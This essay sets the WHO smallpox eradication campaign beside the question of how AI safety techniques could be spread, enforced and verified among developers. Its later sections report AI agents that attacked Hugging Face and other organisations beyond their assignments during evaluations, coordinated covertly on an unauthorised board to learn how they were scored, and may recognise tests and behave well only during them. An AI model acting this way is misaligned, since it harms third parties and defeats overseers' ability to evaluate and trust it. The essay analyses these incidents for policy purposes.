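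The unit set verifiable targets for the national programmes. Vaccinators were to reach at least 80 percent of the people in every area, and at least 95 percent of first vaccinations were to succeed. Independent teams would check the results soon afterwards in a sample of the population. The 80 percent figure had no epidemiological basis. The planners chose it because they thought a good programme could achieve it. Success ultimately depended on the number of cases, so a country that met its vaccination target but still had smallpox had not met the goal.

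WHO published a surveillance report every two or three weeks in its *Weekly Epidemiological Record* and a longer summary twice a year. Fenner and colleagues treat these reports, the annual assembly, and regular meetings of programme staff from different countries as ways of keeping governments committed. A report that showed a country falling behind its neighbours put some pressure on its government, and this was perhaps the strongest pressure WHO could apply.

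The unit was much less strict about methods. In July 1967 it issued a handbook for field staff and called it a draft so that they would feel free to change what did not suit local conditions. Henderson and Arita wanted to avoid the malaria campaign's mistake of imposing one rigid procedure everywhere. Staff had to spend at least a third of their time in the field. Supervisors read their travel diaries where necessary, and over several years WHO moved some of the less effective people to other work or let their contracts end.

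Under this loose system, many countries took years to adopt surveillance and containment, and some in Africa never fully did. Fenner and colleagues believe that a larger staff in Geneva would almost certainly have shortened the campaign, because it could have shown field workers how to contain outbreaks and spent more time with donors. They reject the popular idea that the campaign resembled a well-funded military operation with firm central command.

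### Why the superpowers cooperated

The two superpowers joined the campaign separately and for different reasons. Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) links the Soviet proposal to Nikita Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence with the West, which brought the Soviet Union back into WHO. Soviet leaders were also proud of their record on disease. Lenin had made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1919, and the government presented the end of endemic smallpox in 1936 as a success of the regime. The Soviet Union also had a precedent for cooperation in its work with the League of Nations on typhus in the 1920s, long before it joined the League.

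A worldwide campaign would protect the Soviet Union's southern borders from smallpox and let it display its medical expertise abroad, and it could also improve its relations with other countries. Around the time of Zhdanov's speech, the Soviet government offered smallpox assistance directly to eight countries in Asia and Africa, including India, Indonesia and Ghana.

The American commitment came seven years later. Manela attributes it to President Lyndon Johnson's need for a visible act of international cooperation when the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in the developing world. By then, the US-backed malaria campaign was clearly failing to reach its goal.

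Fenner and colleagues describe a more accidental process. The United States was already paying for measles vaccination in western Africa, and in 1965 its aid agency asked the CDC for technical help. Henderson, then at the CDC, thought African governments could not afford to continue measles control after American aid ended, whereas smallpox eradication could have a permanent result. The CDC proposed combining the two, and in November 1965 the White House announced a programme to protect 105 million people in 18 countries. The aid agency had never considered smallpox control and accepted the larger plan reluctantly.

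Both explanations can be true. Johnson's staff wanted a gesture to mark the United Nations' International Cooperation Year, and American health officials had a plan ready. The prospect of saving money seems to have had little influence, since the government greatly underestimated its spending on vaccination.

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly divided the work, so they did not have to do it together. American money and advisers went mainly to western and central Africa, and Soviet vaccine went mainly to Asia. Neither country had to give up anything important to its security or trust the other much. The Soviet Union was also secretly working on smallpox as a weapon.

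The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a small scale. A Soviet physician, Georgii Nikolaevskij, joined the Geneva unit under Henderson before the Intensified Programme began. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow both helped determine whether suspected cases were smallpox, and WHO sent them specimens in alternate weeks to avoid overloading either one.

Manela finds it paradoxical that rivalry over the developing world helped produce the most successful collaboration of the Cold War. The superpowers competed by offering help, and in this case help from one did not reduce the value of help from the other, because a country could use Soviet vaccine and American vehicles at the same time.

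### Force and intimidation in South Asia

WHO had no power to compel governments, but vaccination teams sometimes forced people to be vaccinated. In the last stage of the campaign in India and Bangladesh, from 1973 to 1975, teams tried to vaccinate everyone around each patient within days, and some people refused. *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign*, by the historian Paul Greenough (1995), showed that foreign epidemiologists and local workers sometimes used threats and physical force. Stanley Music, an American epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh, described teams breaking down locked doors and chasing people who ran away.

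Zhdanov's 1958 report had already recommended compulsory vaccination, which had worked in the Soviet Union, and many governments required it by law. But the laws did not settle whether it was right to hold people down to vaccinate them. Smallpox vaccination carried a small risk of death. When New York vaccinated 6.3 million people after an outbreak in 1947, six died of complications. The villagers had not agreed to take this risk, and some of the people who imposed it were foreigners whom they could not hold to account. Greenough also objected on practical grounds that coercion leaves resentment and may turn people against the next vaccination campaign.

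Participants replied that people were dying needlessly and that one missed contact could start another outbreak in an area that was almost free of smallpox. This is a strong defence for vaccinating people who had just been exposed to a patient, because the vaccine might still protect them. It is weaker for villagers who had not been near a patient and whom teams vaccinated only as a precaution.

Defenders of the coercion also assume that persuasion would have been too slow. Nobody compared villages where teams used force with similar villages where they took more time to explain, so no one can say how much coercion helped end transmission. The teams were under great pressure to finish quickly, partly because funding for another season was never certain.

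### Who deserves the credit

The best-known account of the campaign is its official history, which Henderson and Arita wrote with three others. Both had led the campaign's Geneva unit, Henderson first and then Arita. The history describes the years before 1967 mainly as a time of neglect and attributes much of the later success to the Intensified Programme's money and methods.

*Re-assessing the Foundations*, by Sanjoy Bhattacharya and Carlos Eduardo D'Avila Pereira Campani (2020), disputes the view that the fight against smallpox gathered strength only in the mid-1960s, when the United States began to support the work in western Africa. It argues that international negotiations between 1958 and 1967, together with regional and national work, made the later campaign possible.

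The official history's figures partly support them, since 29 countries and territories stopped transmission in those years. But about three-quarters of the people in those places lived in China, which was not a member of WHO and whose success WHO could not confirm until 1978. The figures are therefore better evidence that national health workers mattered than that WHO's early programme did. Fenner and colleagues acknowledge that countries achieved more between 1959 and 1964 than people in Geneva realised.

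Manela argues that a history of the campaign has to include international organisations, networks of experts and people in the affected countries, not only the two superpowers. Vaccinators had to negotiate with Hausa emirs in northern Nigeria and Hindu villagers in Uttar Pradesh, which officials in Washington or Moscow could not do for them.

The case for the Intensified Programme is strongest in countries that had tried and failed to eliminate smallpox before 1967. India, for example, had failed despite large gifts of Soviet vaccine. Even there, Indian health workers did most of the searching and vaccinating that stopped transmission.

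## Who could pay for and coordinate the spread of AI safety techniques

In the smallpox campaign, WHO gave governments a common goal, arranged a supply of good vaccine, helped countries that could not manage alone, and pressed unwilling ones. No single body does all of this for AI safety, but by December 2026 several bodies, agreements and laws did parts of it.

| Body, agreement or law | What it binds members to do | What it could contribute |
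|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Supply of techniques to member companies |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nothing; members compare methods and run joint tests | Tests and expert advice |
| Companies' own safety policies | Whatever each company has promised, until it changes the policy | Proof that a practice is workable |
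| White House accord | Nothing enforceable; six companies agreed to controls and audits | A common minimum for American developers |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing on safety techniques; the governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents | A route to Chinese developers |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, or face fines | Pressure on unwilling developers |
| California and New York laws | Publish safety plans and report incidents, or face penalties | Pressure to disclose |

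### Industry bodies and national institutes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share safety information. The forum is well suited to spreading a technique because engineers at one company can tell engineers at another what a published paper left out. But it cannot require its members to adopt a technique, and none of these six companies is Chinese.

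Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada have set up institutes that test AI models (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Since 2024 the institutes have worked together in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes resemble the laboratories in Toronto and Bilthoven that tested smallpox vaccine and advised its producers. WHO could reject donated vaccine that failed a test, but most of the institutes get access to a model before its release only if the developer agrees.

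At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made a separate set of safety promises to a Chinese industry alliance. These pledges do not amount to a common goal, because each company sets its own threshold and can later revise it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

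### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent committee of the board oversee the whole system.

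Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could both comply while running very different tests. Vaccine producers had a similar problem before WHO's manual of 1968. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. If the accord spreads particular techniques, it will probably do so through these meetings.

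Four days before the signing, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel through which the two countries could report AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The governments could use the channel to warn each other, but it does not commit them to any safety measure.

Neither agreement has a goal as clear as zero cases of smallpox. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which people had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much would be enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate. AI developers also lack a clear threshold, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable and which capabilities create it. They might find it easier to agree on a narrower goal, such as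 having every company monitor the AI agents it runs internally.

### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the time to slow down had come, though not to stop training models. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

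1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

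Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call to pace development, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not reduce the danger from models that companies use internally, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

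By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Amodei also explained how he expects good practices to spread without a law. When somebody takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" puts a kind of pressure on developers that WHO could not put on governments. But it works only for practices that job candidates know and care about, and only on companies that compete for the same people.

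Critics doubt that Anthropic should lead the effort. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's request for legislation partly addresses the concern about self-regulation, although a company can also gain from rules it helped to write. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to the top also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard it sets for them is still far too low.

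### Laws that can compel adoption

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws now in force. It covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does. Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

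These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to correct the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, while New York can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends going further, with regular risk reports and a published review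 by an independent evaluator.

A fine changes a developer's decision only if the expected fine exceeds what the developer gains by refusing. In the earlier example, adopting the safety technique left the tenth developer 7 worse off because of competition. If a regulator would catch only one refusal in four, the fine would have to exceed 28. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which is 200 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. The state laws therefore depend more on public criticism than on punishment.

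None of these laws requires every developer to use a particular new technique. But the EU's "state of the art" standard changes as the science improves. Once several developers use a method successfully, the Commission can ask the others why they do not. This may currently be the most direct legal route from one developer's discovery to general adoption. It would work less well against a developer with no business in Europe, because the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from it.

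Other international bodies have influenced countries outside their membership by controlling access to something valuable. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observe that states ban flights from countries not certified by the International Civil Aviation Organization. Similarly, governments could refuse to import AI products from countries with inadequate regulation, or make access to computing hardware depend on adequate safety rules. WHO could not make a comparable threat, because withholding vaccine from a country would only have kept smallpox alive there.

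### Proposals for joint research

Developers may want to share some safety research even with rivals. The first *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) calls such research an "area of mutual interest" and compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange despite being competitors. Its examples include methods of evaluating risk, standards for managing it and some ways of verifying what a developer has done. The analogy is good where an accident at one company would damage the whole industry. But both aircraft makers answer to regulators who can ground an unsafe plane, so aviation does not show that mutual interest alone is enough.

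Ho and colleagues consider a joint AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. But companies own those models, so the project might not get good enough access. It might also draw researchers away from the companies, where they can influence how models are built. An international project could supply techniques that no company would develop alone, but the companies would still have to adopt them.

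Some proposals avoid this problem by having a joint body build the most advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would develop models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and a Multinational AGI Consortium that would do so above 10²⁴. Companies could no longer build such models, so universal adoption would need only one developer's consent. But both thresholds are lower than the EU's, and companies would have to give up products they already sell.

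Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that sets a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of national institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would have more authority over developers than WHO had over governments.

Mengesha considers what happens when prevention fails. Companies' safety policies cover the testing and restriction of their own models at length, but include little about a joint response to an emergency. Each company would bear the cost of preparing, while most of the benefit would go to others. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would act in particular scenarios. A company could post a bond, which it would forfeit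 if it failed to act as promised.

The registry would help more to contain an incident than to spread a technique. Companies might also resist it because, as Mengesha acknowledges, they benefit from keeping their intentions vague. But it would show who had no workable plan, which current policies often fail to do.

### Whether money is the obstacle

A shortage of money held back smallpox eradication for years, but the direct cost of safety measures is a much smaller problem for the leading AI developers. If ten developers each hosted 20 outside evaluators at $500,000 a year per evaluator, the total would be $100 million a year. That is about as much as the international contribution to smallpox eradication over 13 years, before adjusting for inflation. The leading developers could afford this. Karpf notes that Anthropic is promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

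Public money would still help where companies have little reason to spend their own. Nobody earns much by making safeguards for open-weight models harder to remove, or by repairing free software that attackers could exploit. An evaluator who depends on one company for income may also hesitate to report that company's failures, so a public body could collect a fee from every frontier developer and pay the evaluators itself.

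The scarcer resources are access to models, experienced researchers and the willingness to accept delay. A fund could compensate a developer for the delay, and in the earlier example the others would gain enough to pay for it. But companies that expected such payments would have a reason to refuse to adopt a technique until they were paid. For safety techniques that slow a developer down, a rule that applies to everybody is therefore likely to achieve more than a subsidy.

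### Secrecy and competition law

Secrecy might explain slow adoption better than a lack of money, since a technique can reveal how a company trains its models. The Lister Institute had the same worry about its vaccine but still let one of its experts advise WHO. AI companies can share a test or describe a failure without handing over their training data, and they can have evaluators sign confidentiality agreements. The problem is harder between governments. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might let inspectors check large training runs without exposing secrets, but note that negotiations over verification often fail. Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle to sharing complete training methods, but less of an obstacle to sharing tests and standards.

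Competition law can stop willing companies from cooperating. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement, including those to limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development could fall into this group. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost such a case could owe three times the damage they caused.

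The legal risk depends on how companies organise the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. In one version, each company decides for itself under public pressure, which Felstead considers legally safe but ineffective. In another, the companies make a formal agreement, which carries the highest risk. A shared auditor who tests all the models and triggers the pauses would be easier to defend. A law requiring the pauses would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Commitments, verification and penalties make a voluntary pause credible, but they also help to prove that the companies made an unlawful agreement.

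Most safety techniques are less vulnerable to this antitrust objection than a pause. Companies that agree to monitor their AI agents are not agreeing to produce less, so a court would be more likely to weigh the agreement's benefits. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could say which kinds of safety agreement they would accept. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

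### National rivalry

Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to overcome, since neither government can legislate for the other. Romero reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

That suspicion has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, counters that such controls leave less room for cooperation. It favours a system centred on the United Nations and cites China's proposal for a World AI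 Cooperation Organization.

The smallpox campaign also involved rival superpowers, but neither had to hold back while the other caught up. A joint pause would require that, but many safety techniques would not. No treaty was needed for DeepSeek to use a training method that Anthropic had published. Governments could also divide the work, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. China already has some experience of regulating its own developers, through rules on labelling AI-generated content and assessing its safety. The United States and China could each require the same technique at home without agreeing on a joint institution. But if the technique were costly, each would want evidence that the other's developers were using it.

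## How remaining cases were found and success was certified

Before they stopped vaccinating against smallpox, governments needed evidence that it had gone from places they could not inspect themselves. Such evidence was easier to get for smallpox than it is for most diseases. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a recognisable rash, and the few who had no symptoms did not pass it on. The virus had no animal host and did not lie dormant in people who had recovered, so if nobody had the rash, the virus was not circulating. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history, gives these features of the disease as the reasons certification was possible.

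About 70 percent of people who survived the severe form of smallpox common in Asia had permanent pockmarks on their faces, so a visitor could tell that the disease had been in a village years earlier. Vaccination left a scar on the arm.

### A visible disease that went unreported

Governments reported 131,776 cases of smallpox in 1967. The true number was probably between 10 and 15 million, according to an estimate cited in Our World in Data's *Why are there differences between reported and estimated cases of smallpox*, so official figures included roughly one case in 75 to one in 115. WHO's staff had assumed that countries were reporting about one in 20, but experience in the field soon changed their estimate to one in 100, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*.

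Cases went unreported mainly because health services were weakest where smallpox was most common. But officials who knew of cases were also often unwilling to report them. In several areas of India, superiors treated a reported case as proof that the local health officer had run a poor vaccination campaign, and transferred him or punished him in other ways. Widespread suppression of reports in the southern state of Mysore led to an outbreak there in 1972.

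Some national governments hid the disease as well. Iran suppressed reports from 1970 to 1972, Iraq from 1971 to 1972 and Somalia in 1976, and for a time WHO wrongly listed all three as free of endemic smallpox. WHO heard rumours of smallpox there from consultants, other agencies' staff and embassies. In 1971 neither WHO nor the Indian government knew of serious outbreaks in a refugee camp in West Bengal until an American epidemiologist recognised smallpox in a television news film.

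Reported cases could therefore fall even when smallpox was not declining. India reported 84,902 cases in 1967 and 12,773 in 1970, but part of the fall came from changes to the reporting system that discouraged reporting.

### Searching India village by village

India's local health centres sent weekly reports to their districts, and from the autumn of 1973 health workers also went out to look for cases. *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the official history, reports that each worker covered one village or one section of a city a day, and that a whole search took 7 to 10 days. The worker showed a picture of a smallpox patient to people such as village leaders, watchmen, teachers, schoolchildren and tea-shop customers, and asked about any similar illness in the past two months. The worker also called at two or three houses in each of four parts of the village, and in the poorest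 section. A nationwide search needed about eight tonnes of forms.

The first searches in the two worst-affected states found far more smallpox than anyone expected.

| State, October 1973 | Cases reported in the week before the search | Cases found by the search | Share of villages with outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 354 | 5,989 | 1.3% |
| Bihar | 134 | 3,826 | 0.9% |

The comparison exaggerates the failure of routine reporting, because the searchers asked about cases over two months and the reports covered one week. Eight weeks of reports at the same rate would have totaled about 2,800 cases in Uttar Pradesh and 1,100 in Bihar. The searchers still found about twice as many in Uttar Pradesh and more than three times as many in Bihar, even though they missed many villages and some entire areas.

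The programme knew about those gaps because it checked the searchers. Each supervisor oversaw four or five workers and revisited some of their villages at random. After each search, a separate state team was supposed to check 100 villages, 10 markets and 30 schools. The inspectors chose the villages hardest to reach, assuming that a worker who had searched those properly had probably searched the easy ones too.

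Rewards helped to overcome concealment. The idea came from Indonesia, where local officials had hidden cases because they feared punishment. A reward showed that the government wanted cases reported, and it gave junior staff a reason to bypass an officer who suppressed reports. Early rewards in India had little effect because health workers kept quiet about them, hoping to claim the money themselves. In October 1974 the programme began paying 50 rupees to the person who reported an outbreak and another 50 to the health worker who received the report. Inspectors could then quickly check whether a searcher had visited a village by asking residents if they had heard of the reward.

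Searchers also questioned people at weekly markets, where two workers could speak to 300 to 500 visitors in a day. In 1976 the programme tested this method in a district of Assam, using workers who did not know where smallpox had occurred. At seven markets they heard about all 13 villages with outbreaks in 1975, 17 of the 32 from 1974, and 4 of the 13 from 1973. The method therefore needed few workers and was reliable for recent outbreaks, but it was much less reliable for older ones.

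Detection became faster as the campaign went on. In the second half of 1973, health workers found 37 percent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and took more than eight weeks to find a quarter of them. By the first half of 1975, they found 67 percent within two weeks, and only 1 percent took more than eight weeks. They never reached their target of 75 percent within two weeks.

The searches also became more thorough. According to the official history, workers switched from sampling houses to visiting all of them in January 1975, although an account quoted by the University of Michigan Library describes workers visiting every household in India by late 1974. The number of workers in each nationwide search rose from about 64,000 in 1973 to 134,000 in 1976. Workers kept looking after India's last case, searching 110 million households between March and November 1976, according to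 the University of Michigan Library's *Zero smallpox*.

Better detection made the programme look like it was failing. In May 1974, foreign journalists who had come to cover India's first nuclear test found the country reporting more than 11,000 smallpox cases in a week. Programme staff explained that much of the apparent increase came from fuller reporting, but few people believed them, and most of the governments they asked for money showed little interest.

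Even at the end, finding a case could depend on one person. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia. Hospital staff treated him for malaria, then mistook his rash for chickenpox and sent him home. He wanted to avoid isolation, so he did not report himself. A nurse who worked with him reported him, possibly for the reward.

### Certifying that smallpox had gone

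Miller and colleagues call certification one of the greatest challenges in any eradication effort, because it is so hard to verify a negative finding in a reasonably short time. WHO developed its procedure between 1973 and 1979. For a country that had recently had endemic smallpox, it worked roughly as follows:

1. The country waited at least two years after its last known case and kept looking for others. A meeting in 1967 had chosen this period without much discussion, but it proved cautious. In the few countries where outbreaks came to light after smallpox had apparently gone, they did so within 10 to 34 weeks.
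2. Where the severe form had been common, teams looked for pockmarks on children's faces and asked when each scarred child had been ill. An illness more recent than the last reported case would have meant that the country had missed an outbreak. Surveys in 34 African and 5 Asian countries found no such child.
3. Health workers sent specimens from suspicious rashes to laboratories in Atlanta or Moscow. The number tested rose from 288 in 1974 to more than 4,200 in 1978 and 1979. None contained smallpox virus after October 1977.
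4. Officials in some countries recorded every rumour of smallpox in a register and investigated it. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person anywhere who reported a genuine case spread from one person to another. Nobody ever collected it.
5. The government put its evidence into a report, and an international commission of independent experts came to check it. The members chose where to go and usually spent one to three weeks in the field.
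6. A Global Commission reviewed the evidence for the whole world.

Pockmark surveys could be checked by looking at the results for older children. Some of them must have had smallpox while it was still common, so a team that found no scars at all had probably not looked properly. The mild form of the disease left too few scars for this to work. In Somalia, only 7 percent of patients had five or more facial pockmarks a year later. Health workers there and in Ethiopia reported and tested cases of chickenpox instead, because they reasoned that a system good enough to find most chickenpox would also find smallpox.

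The international commissions could examine only a tiny part of any population, so they asked whether the country's own surveillance would have detected smallpox if it had been there. They could declare themselves satisfied or list the further measures they required.

WHO had to learn how to make these commissions independent. A senior Brazilian health official chaired the first one, which assessed South America in 1973, even though Brazil was the main country under review. The commission examined the records superficially and recommended that routine vaccination continue. Its verdict turned out to be right, but its methods gave outsiders little reason to trust it.

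The next year, WHO invited members from Australia and Malaysia to join the commission for Indonesia. Their countries would have been among the first to suffer if smallpox had survived there. Both members arrived very doubtful that smallpox was gone, and one suspected there were cases in the slums of Jakarta. WHO's staff welcomed their doubt, because a sceptic who changed his mind would be more convincing to others. The Indonesian official responsible for disease control told the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone".

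WHO required special evidence from 79 countries. International commissions certified 63 of them, and WHO assessed the other 16 through expert visits or detailed reports. Elsewhere, where it had little reason to doubt the government's word, WHO accepted a signed government statement that there had been no smallpox for two years.

On 9 December 1979 the Global Commission approved the last two countries, China and Democratic Kampuchea (now Cambodia). It concluded that smallpox had been eradicated throughout the world and that there was no evidence it would return as an endemic disease. The commission had ties to the campaign. Arita, who by then led WHO's smallpox unit, was the commission's secretary, and the unit drafted its final report. The commission also did not know about outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s, caused by people who still practised variolation. WHO learned of them only in 1984.

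The conclusion was nevertheless well founded, because the virus could survive only by infecting new people. If each case led to the next in two or three weeks, two years of undetected smallpox would have required 35 to 50 successive rounds of infection without anyone reporting a rash.

### What an outsider can see of a safety technique

To confirm that an AI developer has adopted a safety technique, an outsider has to find out whether the developer uses it and whether it works. Three kinds of evidence are available, but each is incomplete.

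| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss | Nearest equivalent for smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | What the developer has promised | Whether staff follow the policy, and for which models | A government's vaccination plan |
| Tests of a model | How the model behaves in the situations tested | How it behaves in other situations or with other safeguards | Laboratory tests of vaccine |
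| Behaviour in use | Failures that somebody noticed and reported | All other failures | Reported cases |

A company's written policy is the easiest evidence of its safety practices to obtain, but also the weakest. To check a promise to monitor AI agents, for example, an outsider would need records of which agents the company monitors, how often the monitor raises an alarm and how staff respond. WHO accepted signed statements only from countries where smallpox was unlikely. By the same standard, inspectors should visit frontier developers, which train the models most likely to be dangerous.

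Tests provide better evidence about the model itself. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from pre-release tests of a version of GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. All the attacks were simulated. OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity were switched off, so the figures measure the model's tendencies without that protection rather than how well the released product was protected.

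### Models that recognise tests

A test can become much less reliable when models can recognise it. Suppose a third of the models sent for testing would be dangerous in use, and a test catches 90 percent of these and passes every safe model. A model that passes then has about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 45 percent of all dangerous models, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to about 22 percent.

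Developers can make this worse without meaning to. If they retrain a model after each failure until it passes, they may make it safer or only teach it what tests look like. Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, using records of real tasks, or examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. But a test that is safe to run usually differs from real use in some way that a capable model might notice.

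Even when a model can't recognise a test, passing it doesn't rule out rare failures. If the model completes 10,000 independent runs without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

People hid smallpox cases, but the virus could not detect a search and change its behaviour in response. AI evaluators may have to allow for concealment by both the developer and the model.

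### Breaches that came to light in 2026

The strongest evidence about how well anyone detects AI failures comes from incidents outside the simulations. In the best documented one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

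In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored, so the incident also shows how agents can turn their attention from a task to the test.

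Something similar had happened in Bihar in 1974. Over six weeks, the medical officer for the district around the steel city of Jamshedpur received 125 notices from other places that had traced outbreaks to his district, but the notices led to little action. Fifteen separate authorities ran health services in the city, and nobody was responsible for reporting cases among its migrant workers. When a special team finally organised a search, it found 1,479 cases in the city alone. Both times, people elsewhere noticed the harm before the people responsible for its source did.

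OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began, within India's two-week target for finding a smallpox outbreak. But a smallpox patient infected a few people over weeks, while the agents had finished their attack in three days.

Other breaches took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one model had planted a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

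A delay of months may mean that the company discovered a breach late, needed time to investigate and warn the victims, or was reluctant to admit what had happened. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organisations all began in the companies' own evaluations, so a regulator who examined only products on sale would have missed them.

### Whether logs make failures easier to trace

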